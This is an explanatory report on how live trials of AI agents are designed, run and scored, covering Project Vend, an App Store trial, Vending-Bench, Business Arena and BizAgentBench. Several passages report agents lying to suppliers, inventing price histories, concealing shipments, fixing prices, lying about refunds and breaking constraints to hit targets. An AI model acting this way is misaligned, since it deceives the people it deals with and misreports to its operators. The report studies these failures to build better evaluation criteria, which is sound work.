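# Testing AI agents on real work with real consequences: how live trials are designed, run and judged

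## What a live trial of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions as well as answer questions. A live trial is an evaluation in which the agent's actions affect the real world, within limits set by the operator, the person or organisation that runs the trial and is responsible for it. During 2025 and 2026, companies and research groups ran trials in which agents kept a small shop, published a phone app and controlled devices in homes. Most testing of language models still relies on fixed questions or closed software environments, where mistakes harm no one. Mistakes in a live trial can cost a customer money or waste a stranger's time, so the operator has to plan for the people the agent may affect as well as for the measurement.

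### One decision, from a message to a price

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran it in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the messaging platform Slack and change prices at the checkout.

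Suppose a customer of such a shop complains that a can of lemonade costs $3.00 there and $2.50 in the café downstairs. In the usual setup, the complaint first reaches the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and schedule. The scaffold combines the standing instructions, a description of each tool, the recent conversation and the new complaint into one long text. It sends this text to the model, which produces a continuation.

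That continuation can be a request to use a tool instead of a reply to the customer. For example, the right price for lemonade depends on what the shop paid for it, so before changing the price the model may request a search of the shop's notes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, other software carries out the request, and the result comes back as more text. If the notes give a wholesale cost of $1.40, the scaffold adds that figure to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model then writes a second request, to set the price of lemonade to $2.50. The scaffold passes it to the checkout system, which changes the price and returns a confirmation. On the next pass the model answers the customer without requesting another tool, so the loop stops until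 another message arrives or the schedule starts it again.

Ordinary software handles the model's requests, so an operator can use it to refuse a price below cost or hold a request until a person approves it. This division of labour also affects what a trial measures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together. A trial of the same model with poorer notes or a clumsier pricing tool therefore tests a different agent.

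The agent had to get the cost of the lemonade from notes because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, is limited. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's recent models have a window of one million tokens and its other models 200,000. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all use up space, and accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. Running a shop for weeks generates more text than the agent can take in, so the agent in Project Vend had tools for saving balances and cash-flow projections. Some scaffolds also summarise the older parts of a conversation. In both cases, the agent works from only part of its history, and an error in the notes carries over into the next price it sets.

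The log records the agent's messages, stated reasoning and tool use. For the lemonade, it would hold the complaint, the look-up, the price request, the confirmation and the reply. The log is different from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces that it has booked a flight. The announcement is in the log, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the outcome is the price on the checkout screen.

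An evaluator who has both can distinguish goal completion, side effects and human intervention. Goal completion is whether the agent reached the stated end, whatever it did on the way. A side effect is a change the task did not ask for, such as the agent cancelling a discount on crisps while handling the price request. Human intervention is any help, correction or approval a person gives during a run, such as an employee correcting the price by hand.

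### Consequential is not the same as difficult

A task is consequential if its outcome changes someone's money, safety, rights or time outside the test. The lemonade qualifies, even at fifty cents a can, because it involves real money. A hard mathematics problem may not qualify, even if a model works on it for days. If the answer stays in the evaluator's files, it affects nobody outside the test, whether it is right or wrong.

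It is just as common for two nearly identical commands to have very different consequences. In Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema*, a technical reference for makers of connected devices, locking the front door and unlocking it are the same command with one value changed from true to false. An agent that can lock the door can therefore also unlock it, which could let an intruder in while people are asleep upstairs.

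The safeguards for Google's voice assistant depend on a command's consequences, not its difficulty. Google's *Secondary User Verification* lets a device maker require explicit confirmation or a PIN before the assistant switches off a security camera, but not before it switches off a lamp, although both devices use the same on/off command. A maker can also require the check for opening a door only when the owner's key fob is not nearby. The Chinese-language edition, Google's *次要使用者驗證*, lists the cases in which a product must ask for a PIN to pass certification, including opening a garage or gate, disarming an alarm, and unlocking (but not locking) a lock.

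Time is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. They stopped both rehearsals short of submission because test submissions would have burdened Apple's review queue. Those submissions would have taken up the working hours of people who had never heard of the experiment, though they would have put no money or safety at risk.

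### The range from question sets to live trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. Kapoor and colleagues arrange benchmarks and other evaluations in five levels. The first and simplest is a single question with a single answer, as in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The second is open-ended chat. The third is agent benchmarks that score only the outcome, such as SWE-bench, where the agent fixes bugs in real software projects and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The fourth adds analysis of the logs to find out how the agent succeeded or failed. The fifth is what they call open-world evaluation.

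When tests moved from asking questions to evaluating agents, the agents needed an environment to act in. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes how *WebArena* provided a self-hosted copy of the web and *OSWorld* a working computer desktop. These environments are sandboxes: the agent really clicks, types and deletes, but its actions affect no one outside. They have become more demanding, and *OSWorld 2.0* has roughly hour-long desktop tasks in which new messages arrive while the agent works.

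In this report, a simulation is a test in which software stands in for the customers, suppliers or devices, and nothing outside the test changes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula simulates the customers.

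For each product, a language model supplies a reference price, a base level of sales and an elasticity, which expresses how strongly sales respond to price. To calculate sales, the program uses the elasticity to turn the percentage gap between the agent's price and the reference price into a factor, then multiplies base sales by that factor. It then adjusts for the weekday, the month and the weather, raises the figure for a good variety of products and lowers it for too many, adds random noise, and caps the result at the stock available.

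The lemonade can illustrate the simulation's central step, with invented numbers and the simplest possible factor. Suppose the reference price is $2.50, base sales are ten cans a day and the elasticity is −2. At $3.00 the price is 20% above the reference, so sales fall by 40%, to six cans. With a wholesale cost of $1.40, the daily profit is 6 × $1.60 = $9.60. At $2.50 the shop sells all ten cans and earns 10 × $1.10 = $11.00. Cutting the price from $3.00 to $2.50 therefore raises profit, and in the simulation it will do so on average every time anyone runs the test. A real customer might still go downstairs, or come back the next day and ask for a price of $2.00.

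Simulated businesses have multiplied since. *AutoVend* (2026), a vending benchmark, lists predecessors that simulate a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. It also lists a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. A live trial uses real money, and people take the place of the formula.

### Open-world evaluation and its five dimensions

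Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for tests on long, messy, real-world tasks, which researchers assess by studying a few runs closely. They classify evaluations along five dimensions.

Openness is whether the evaluation takes place among live users, services or platforms rather than in a sandbox. Complexity and duration describe whether the job would take a person minutes or hours, or days or weeks over many steps that depend on one another. The third dimension is the number of tasks, since close inspection is practical only for one task or a handful. The fourth, human intervention, is whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle incidental to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated visitors. Setting up the environment does not count as intervention. The last dimension is whether the evaluation relies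 mainly on in-depth reading of the logs or on one aggregate score over many runs.

An evaluation belongs to the category because of its overall pattern, not any single dimension, so the category overlaps with live trials but does not match them exactly. Kapoor and colleagues include *Claude Plays Pokémon*, in which a model played a children's video game, and a project in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Both were sandboxed, so neither was a live trial. They qualify for the category as single long-running tasks with human intervention and qualitative assessment, although the group's survey table lists the human role in the Pokémon run as set-up only, which suggests that the criteria fit loosely.

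A live test can also resemble an ordinary benchmark in almost every other way. One example would be a test in which an agent unlocks a hundred real front doors on command and is scored pass or fail. Some real work by agents is not an evaluation. When Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, the main purpose was to ship repairs. Kapoor and colleagues count such work only if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

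*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. The study gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and open access to the web, then had the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's work. The test was open-world by the five dimensions, with a long task and a result judged by specialists. But it was only marginally a live trial, because the main thing at stake outside the test was the graders' time, which they had agreed to give.

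### The parts of a trial

Every live trial has the same nine parts, even if its operator has not considered all of them. The table describes them for the first phase of Project Vend and the App Store trial.

| Part | Office shop | App Store trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffold | Instructions to run the shop at a profit, with saved notes | OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, set to check for news every five minutes |
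| Tools | Web search, email, notes, Slack, checkout prices | Command line and browser on a virtual Mac; email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts |
| Budget | An opening cash balance, with an hourly charge for physical help | A deliberately generous allowance for running the model |
| Operator | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The research team |
| Willing participants | Employees who used the shop; Andon Labs staff who restocked it | Team members who answered requests for help |
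| Outsiders | Few, since the email tool reached no real business | Apple's reviewers; anyone who downloads the app |
| Stopping rule | Bankruptcy below a balance of $0; the phase lasted about a month | Publication, after approval by the team |
| Record | Messages, the agent's notes, the shop's value over time | All actions, reasoning traces and screenshots |

"Budget" can mean the money the agent can spend in the world, such as the shop's cash, or the money the operator pays to run the model. Kirgis and colleagues set the running budget at $3,000 in credits, with further credits for computing and a limit of six days.

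Outsiders are people affected by the agent's actions who did not agree to join the trial. They are the easiest part of it to leave out of a plan, because no one has to recruit them.

A stopping rule defines in advance what ends a run. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, the run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. In the App Store trial, publication marks success, but a live trial also needs a rule for when to give up, because the agent's continued attempts may burden people outside the trial.

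### Live in some parts, staged in others

An operator can make each connection between the agent and the world real or staged. In Project Vend, the goods, customers and checkout prices were real, but the email tool could not send real email. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler, staff at Andon Labs received the message and played the wholesaler, and nobody told the agent. A trial built like this can provide evidence about how an agent treats paying customers, but not much about how it would fare with a supplier who wants to overcharge it.

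How much of a trial is staged can also change over time. The rehearsals for the App Store trial used the real scaffold and tools, but only the main run went to Apple's reviewers. Vending-Bench is a simulation, but its agent uses a working search engine, and the invented wholesalers' replies draw on facts about actual companies.

An agent may notice that part of a trial is staged. In Project Vend, the agent discovered that it was talking to people over Slack, not by email as its instructions said. Discrepancies like this can lead a model to recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which may change how it behaves. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They reasoned that concealment works less and less well on capable models, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested. They accept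 that the argument is weaker for alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves when it thinks no one is checking.

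## Deciding whether a task needs a live trial

A live trial usually costs more per run than a simulation, and its failures can harm people who never agreed to take part, so an operator needs a good reason to run one. The usual reason is that benchmarks poorly predict what an agent would do in the world. That argument has four premises, some much stronger than others.

### The four premises and their objections

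The argument starts from the claim that benchmarks favour tasks an evaluator can specify exactly and grade automatically. *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2025), which tests language models with a simulated lemonade stand, is an extreme case. The number of cups sold per hour is (50 − 10p) × m × ε, where p is the price, m is a multiplier for the time of day (0.3 at 6 a.m., 1.5 at noon) and ε is random noise of up to 10% either way. A cup costs $0.37 to make. Without the multiplier and the noise, hourly profit before running costs is (50 − 10p)(p − 0.37), which is highest at a price of about $2.69. Opening for all fifteen hours each day at that price earns about $18,811 over the 30 days, after running costs of $5 an hour.

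The evaluator therefore knows the best possible result before any model plays, and can calculate how much money each mistake loses. The best of the 2025 models that Vyas tested, OpenAI's o3, made $13,301, or 71% of the optimum. GPT-4.1 mini charged an average of $1.00 a cup, and Vyas calculates that underpricing cost it $8,127. An evaluator can't calculate such losses for a real stall, because no one has a formula for how its customers behave.

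Benchmark designers can choose messier tasks, though, so vague instructions alone don't make a live trial necessary. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business, and keeps the loose wording and unstated requirements. The best agent scored 64.41 out of 100. Tasks with vague results are harder to include in a benchmark. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws on projects that professionals had already completed, and excludes any task whose result can't be checked. Designing a role-playing game with monsters doesn't qualify, but reproducing an existing game does, because software can compare the maps and characters with the original. Clients presumably ask for new designs more often than reproductions.

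The next premise is that exactly specified tasks are easy to train for. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can optimise for anything specified precisely enough to score. Harbor, for example, is a platform both for running evaluations and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding. Test questions also leak into training data. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by publishing only about 10% of their tasks and rotating the public set. Keeping tasks secret helps less than it seems to, because a developer can still train on public tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones.

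Developers can also train for a live trial, for example by training an agent on vending before a vending trial. Training for a test is not always a fault. Sun and colleagues observe that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used, checkable test, and that deployment often follows. The value of such training depends on whether the ability carries over to other work. In their results, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on their easiest tasks and under 10% on the hardest, although it had reached 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Training does not explain all of that gap, since most of their tasks also require graphical software.

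The third premise is that real work adds unclear goals, delays and people with aims of their own. Simulating a trick that the programmer has not thought of is much harder than simulating a late delivery. Fortune (2026) describes how about 25 of its editors and reporters tried to break a purchasing agent made by Andon Labs, one of them by using Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead. Kapoor and colleagues recount how staff at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a later version of Project Vend's shop agent into giving its products away. This is the strongest of the four premises, but it applies only where other people can respond to the agent.

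The last premise is that an early failure in a small trial does less damage than the same failure later, at scale. The early live trials were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000. A pricing error in a business of that size costs little. However, the size of a business does not limit the harm its agent can do. An agent that runs one refrigerator can still email an accusation to a stranger if it has an email tool, and an agent that controls one lock can let in a burglar.

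Some failures also appear only at scale. Kapoor and colleagues published a single app and concluded that app stores should prepare for thousands of automated submissions. Their trial showed that an agent can produce such a submission, but not what happens to a review queue that receives thousands. The people harmed by an early failure may also not be the ones who benefit from the lesson, so reducing overall harm does not settle whether the trial treats them fairly.

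### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

If benchmarks always flattered agents, a reader could simply mark every score down. But the errors go in both directions.

Scores can be too high because the test covers only a narrow part of the job. On SWE-bench, automatic tests accept many software repairs that a project's maintainers would reject. On multiple-choice medical questions, a model scores better by always guessing than by admitting uncertainty, but guessing does harm in a clinic. Average accuracy also hides inconsistency. In separate work, several members of Kapoor's group found that agents had improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy.

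Benchmark scores can be too low because an agent that could do the job fails on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA or a website's limit on requests. Small budgets can also lower scores. The App Store trial cost about $1,000, and the agents that wrote a C compiler used about $20,000. At those prices, a benchmark of a hundred tasks would cost $100,000 or $2 million per model, so benchmark designers choose shorter tasks and give agents less to spend. The average over many cheap attempts is a poor measure of what an agent can achieve with a generous budget and a person to clear obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues most want to know that upper limit, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common.

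This second group of errors is a weaker argument for live trials than it first appears, because a sandbox test can also have a bigger budget, as the C compiler project did, or a person to solve CAPTCHAs. The evidence that benchmarks understate ability supports running a few expensive, closely watched tests, but it doesn't show that those tests have to affect anyone.

### Business Arena and the case for simulating first

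Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that a live business is an unsuitable first test for an agent. The agent's errors can waste money, mislead customers or break regulations, and the losses can't be reversed. Market conditions also change between runs, so an evaluator can't test two models under the same conditions. The group, mostly from Alibaba, built a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses across borders.

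The agent starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days. The designers compressed a full year of holidays and seasons into those days. The agent has more than 60 tools for finding suppliers, setting prices, advertising, borrowing, answering buyers and applying for permits. When it ends a day, the program simulates buyers choosing among sellers, rivals changing their prices, shipments travelling and bills falling due.

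Much of the data is real. The 965 supplier offers, covering 135 products, come from Alibaba listings, with the suppliers' names masked. Tariffs come from a World Bank database, and seasonal demand follows official retail statistics from the United States, Europe and China. The agent can also consult Google Trends search figures, but the designers adjusted these to correlate with the demand their program generates, and real sellers can't count on such a correlation. The buyers and the 60 rival sellers are software. The rivals follow ten scripts, including one that undercuts the median price and another that never changes its prices.

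A simulation can reward tricks that would not work in a real business, and Pan and colleagues took several precautions against this. File permissions keep the agent away from the program's code and hidden data. The final score is not the cash balance but

cash + 97% of money owed or held in escrow + 85% of the value of stock − debts.

An agent that fills its warehouse on the last day therefore loses $15 on every $100 of stock. Selling without a required permit brings a fine, which for the k-th offence is

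max($500, 15% of the order's value) × min(k, 5).

For small orders, the fine starts at $500 and rises by $500 with each offence until it reaches $2,500, where it stays. Ten offences cost at least $20,000, a quarter of the starting money, so an agent cannot cheaply treat fines as a business expense.

The designers also ran scripted strategies that differed in only one respect. Choosing products on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two lazy alternatives, buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest goods. Setting prices to cover the full cost of delivery earned $50,300 more than an extreme markup. The shortcuts the designers thought of therefore earned less, but a capable agent might find others.

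The same comparisons show that a shop can neglect its customers and still score well. Well-researched replies to customers added only $5,600 over generic ones, and ignoring customers altogether was just $100 worse than replying generically. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most profitable model, turned 57% of inquiries into sales and left many unanswered or incomplete, while Claude Opus 4.8 converted 84% and made far less money.

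Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every run. The best strategy that human experts scripted, using only information available to the agents, reached $436,195.

The shop has a fixed cost of $200 a day, so an agent that did no trading would finish with about $74,000. MiniMax M2.5 finished about $53,000 below that, almost entirely because of fines for trading without permits, which averaged $51,750. A simulation lets an operator find this problem before the agent incurs real fines.

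In Business Arena, the evaluator can also save the state of the market, let the agent make a decision, then restore the saved state and try a different decision. No live trial can be rerun this way, so nobody could find out how many cans the office shop would have sold on the same Tuesday at a different price.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their agent works through tidy, purpose-built tools, so their results do not show whether it could update a live storefront or manage a real inbox. They describe testing on production systems as complementary to their own approach. They therefore disagree with Kapoor and colleagues less than it seems, since ranking 15 models fairly requires identical conditions and many runs, while finding out whether any agent can get an app published requires submitting one to Apple.

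### What simulated profit predicts about a real shop

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business described earlier, was an early test of whether agents stay coherent over long periods. Each run used more than 20 million tokens. According to Steel.dev, a site that catalogues benchmarks, every model lost coherence in some runs, including the models that usually made a profit.

Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, is harsher. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The business runs for a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515, from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428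 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the older Opus 5 ($11,182). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would clear $206 a day for 302 days and make roughly $63,000, about four times the leading model's average.

Some of the money came from dishonest behaviour. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 had earlier set a record while inventing rival bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. It cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would act this way in a live business. This uncertainty matters for profit as well as safety. If an agent's margin depends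 on cheating simulated suppliers, its balance is a poor forecast of what it would earn in a live business, where suppliers can sue.

A simulation can miss failures that a live trial exposes. Anthropic presented its office shop as the logical next step after the Vending-Bench simulation, and the shop's first phase went badly. Kapoor and colleagues attribute its losses to poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed the discounting problem because it modelled customers with a formula, so they could not ask for discounts.

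Simulations are better at predicting the kind of mistake an agent will make. When a Gemini agent ran a café in Stockholm, it ordered thousands of unneeded gloves and napkins. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The Vending-Bench simulation was meant to expose this kind of failure, in which an agent loses track of the business over a long run.

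In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and run real online businesses. In its first results, from December 2026, three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). A service that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but spent little on advertising, and it ranked first with an average loss of $89.

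The contrast with Vending-Bench 2 shows that the simulation assumes demand. Its program supplies the vending machine with customers from the first day, whereas a new website has none until people find it, and an agent that makes little effort can do better there than one that tries and fails. The contrast is limited evidence, because seventy-seven hours is very short next to a simulated year, most new businesses spend money before they earn any, and the OpenAI model was not the one that leads the simulated leaderboard.

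The two simulations give conflicting results. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but was outside the top six on the September leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2. GLM-5.2 was sixth on that leaderboard, yet it paid an average of $18,400 in fines in Business Arena. So at most one of the simulations can be a good guide to which model would run a given shop best.

The comparisons above all change several things at once. A proper test would run the same agent, with the same scaffold and stock, in a real shop and in a simulated copy, then compare the accounts. Until someone does that, a high simulated profit is a reason to consider a live trial, but the dollar figure should not go into a business plan. Simulated profit is probably most reliable as a forecast for actual vending machines. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that agents do better in simpler operations, and that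 cafés and shops, with their staff and city regulators, are messier.

### Real work that never takes effect

A middle option between a simulation and a live trial is to give the agent real work and have someone judge the result, without anyone using it. The shop's agent could propose a lemonade price every morning without access to the checkout. An experienced shopkeeper could then judge whether the prices were sensible, but nobody would learn whether customers would have paid them.

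*GDPval*, from OpenAI, applies this idea to professional work, using long tasks whose results are meant to be graded by expert reviewers by hand. However, many quoted GDPval scores come from GDPval-AA, a variant in which a language model grades the results. Kapoor and colleagues observe that this makes the same tasks much more like an ordinary benchmark, so it is worth checking whether experts or a model graded the results before citing a score.

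The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real paid freelance projects. Its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. Sun and colleagues explain that both tests depend on human judgment because software has trouble checking results as varied as reports, spreadsheets and designs.

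A paid project involves more than producing the final file. A freelancer also has to find the client, agree a price, work out what the client actually wants and respond when the client changes the brief. Later the client may discover a fault, withhold payment or ask for a refund. A score for finished work doesn't measure any of this, or how serious the failures are. An inferior design may be slightly dull, or it may contain a wrong measurement that goes to the factory, and the difference matters a great deal to the client.

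The scaffold also affects these scores. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two commercial products and got 64.41 with Claude Code and 53.45 with Codex. Operators should therefore test with the scaffold they plan to deploy.

### A decision procedure

The first step is to write down a question whose answer could turn out to be "no". "Can an agent run a shop?" is too broad. "Can it keep accurate stock records for six months?" and "Can customers talk it into selling below cost?" are specific enough to use. Most proposals for a live trial contain several such questions, and often only one of them has to be tested in the real world.

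The next step is to decide what has to be real for the result to be valid. A simulation is enough to test memory, arithmetic, planning and obedience to written rules. An expert can judge the quality of finished work before anyone relies on it. Testing how strangers or institutions will react, or whether the agent can cope with real websites and equipment, requires at least one live connection.

Even when a task needs a live trial, it is worth running a simulation first. An agent that trades without permits in Business Arena should not get a real company account, though the operator should first check the log, since a broken tool may have caused the failure. Passing the simulation is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real task will contain things the designers left out.

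To estimate the harm, the operator should look at what the agent's tools permit rather than what the agent will probably do. A tool that can set any price can set a price of zero, so the shop could lose up to its entire stock this way. The operator should also consider who would bear the loss. Anthropic could afford to lose a refrigerator full of drinks, but a supplier who shipped goods to a fictitious buyer might be hurt by the loss.

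Then the operator has to ask whether anyone could undo the damage. The operator can refund an overcharge, but can't give reviewers back their time or make a leaked address private again. If the operator can bear the loss and reverse it, a small live trial with a spending limit is reasonable. If the damage would be serious and permanent, that part of the trial should stay staged, even if this leaves the question only partly answered. Small but permanent harm to outsiders falls in between, and the best course is to cause it as few times as possible. Kapoor and colleagues did this by stopping their rehearsals before the app reached Apple.

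The table applies the procedure to five questions.

| Question | Least risky test that can answer it | What a live failure could do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent keep correct stock records for a year? | Simulation | Waste money on surplus stock | Partly, by reselling it |
| Is its translation of a contract good enough to sell? | Real work that an expert judges and nobody uses | Lead a client to sign the wrong terms | Often not |
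| Will customers talk it into giving goods away? | Live trial with little stock | Empty the shelves | The operator can absorb the loss |
| Will Apple accept its app? | One live submission, after rehearsals that stop short | Waste reviewers' time or put a bad app on sale | The operator can withdraw the app but cannot return the time |
| Will it unlock a door for a stranger with a convincing story? | A staged visit, with an actor and a lock on an empty room | Let an intruder into a home | No |

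In the door test, only the house behind the lock has to be fake. A real person can tell the story and improvise, which no script does well.

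## Defining success beyond reaching the goal

Suppose an operator tells a shop's agent to earn a profit of $1,300 from lemonade in a month. The shop sells 1,000 cans at $2.50 each and pays its supplier $1.40 per can, so it is on track to earn $1,100. The agent then falsely tells the supplier that a competitor has offered the same cans at $1.15. The supplier matches the price, and the shop earns $1,350.

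The run is a success if goal completion is the only measure, because the target is a figure in the accounts and that figure doesn't show that the agent sent a false message. An honest agent that finished the month at $1,100 would count as a failure, and an operator who compared the two on profit would choose the dishonest one.

Simulated shops have produced rankings with this flaw. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the models Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview engaged in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often, but it also performed worse, so a ranking by bank balance puts the better-behaved model lower. Its better conduct may not be why it performed worse. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many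 reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the scaffold had to condense its history more than twice as often.

AI agents under pressure to reach a target can break rules to do so. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models in scenarios where a performance figure conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Some versions of the scenarios mandated the outcome, and others only rewarded a good figure. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across the models, and most models broke the constraint in at least a quarter of cases. Some models later judged their own runs unethical, so asking a model whether a practice is acceptable can't replace observing what it does when its target depends on that practice.

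### Writing criteria that an agent can fail

An operator who defines success after the run can fit the definition to whatever happened. Reactions to the C compiler and to a web browser that agents built at the software company Cursor were sharply divided, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to targets that nobody had stated clearly. Both projects were impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software for other people to use. Users complained that the compiler, as supplied, could not handle the simplest beginner's program.

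A usable criterion specifies the evidence to check, who judges it and what counts as failure. "Treat suppliers honestly" specifies none of these. A better version is "No message to a supplier contradicts the shop's records on prices, orders or payments, and a person who did not build the agent checks every message that mentions a competing offer." A first reading of the log is enough to show that the invented lemonade offer fails this criterion.

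To measure whether the agent obeys rules and the law, the operator lists each obligation and counts both how often the agent could have broken it and how often it did, because two unlicensed sales out of three are a different finding from two out of three thousand. Some rules can be checked with a timestamp alone, such as the requirement, reported by Faisal, that businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench deliver products within 24 hours. The businesses also had to offer easy refunds, which someone must define before checking, perhaps as one message and three days. A lawyer must read the log to check for price-fixing, because a lawful price match and an unlawful agreement can result in the same price.

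Rules also become harder to obey as they accumulate. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) counts a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a policy. Its three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% within the rules. The share completed within the rules fell from 18.2% with one active policy to 7.1% with five or more. The agents are too old for these percentages to describe current models, but an office shop can easily have more than five rules.

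To measure side effects, the operator records the state of every system the agent can reach before and after the run, then counts the changes that the task did not require. This comparison misses changes outside those systems, such as a wholesaler holding forty cases for an order that never comes, so someone also has to ask the people the agent dealt with.

To measure honesty, the evaluator samples the agent's messages and checks each factual claim against the records. The evaluator should count the results for messages to customers and to the operator separately, because an agent may tell a customer the truth about a late delivery but leave it out of the operator's weekly report. To catch such omissions, the evaluator also picks important events from the ledger and checks whether they appear in the report.

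### Goal, process and protection in BizAgentBench

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these criteria in one definition of success. The researchers, from Peking University and the payments company Ant International, turned real payment procedures into 50 simulated tasks and disguised the confidential details. The agent searches 789 documents, some outdated or written for a different product, and must find the tools it needs among 601. A language model plays the customer, who supplies facts when asked and approves specific transactions.

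A run succeeds only if it passes three kinds of check:

success = goal AND process AND protection.

The goal checks cover the outcome the customer requested. The process checks cover requirements the agent must meet along the way, such as getting approval before a payment or keeping a minimum balance throughout. The protection checks cover things the agent must leave alone and side effects it must not cause.

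In one task, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The customer owes an accountant $60 at once and another $40 two minutes later. One agent paid the $60 immediately, which emptied the account. After an $18.66 refund and a $50 adjustment arrived, the agent paid the $40, and the account closed at $28.66. The goal check passed because both payments went through and the closing balance was above the minimum, and the breach shows only in the balance history.

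The designers also tested the checks. Each task has a reference run that passes every check, which proves the task is possible. The designers then tried valid alternative routes, which the checks should accept, and deliberate violations, which the checks should reject. Ordinary code scores each run from ledgers, receipts and the order of events, so the main score does not depend on a language model's judgment.

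The table gives the results for six of the ten models, as percentages. The last column is the share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all three runs. Claude Opus 5 had only one run per task.

| Model | Goal | Process | Protection | All three checks | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 64.0 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 40.0 |
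| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 | 43.3 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 43.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 32.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 18.7 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

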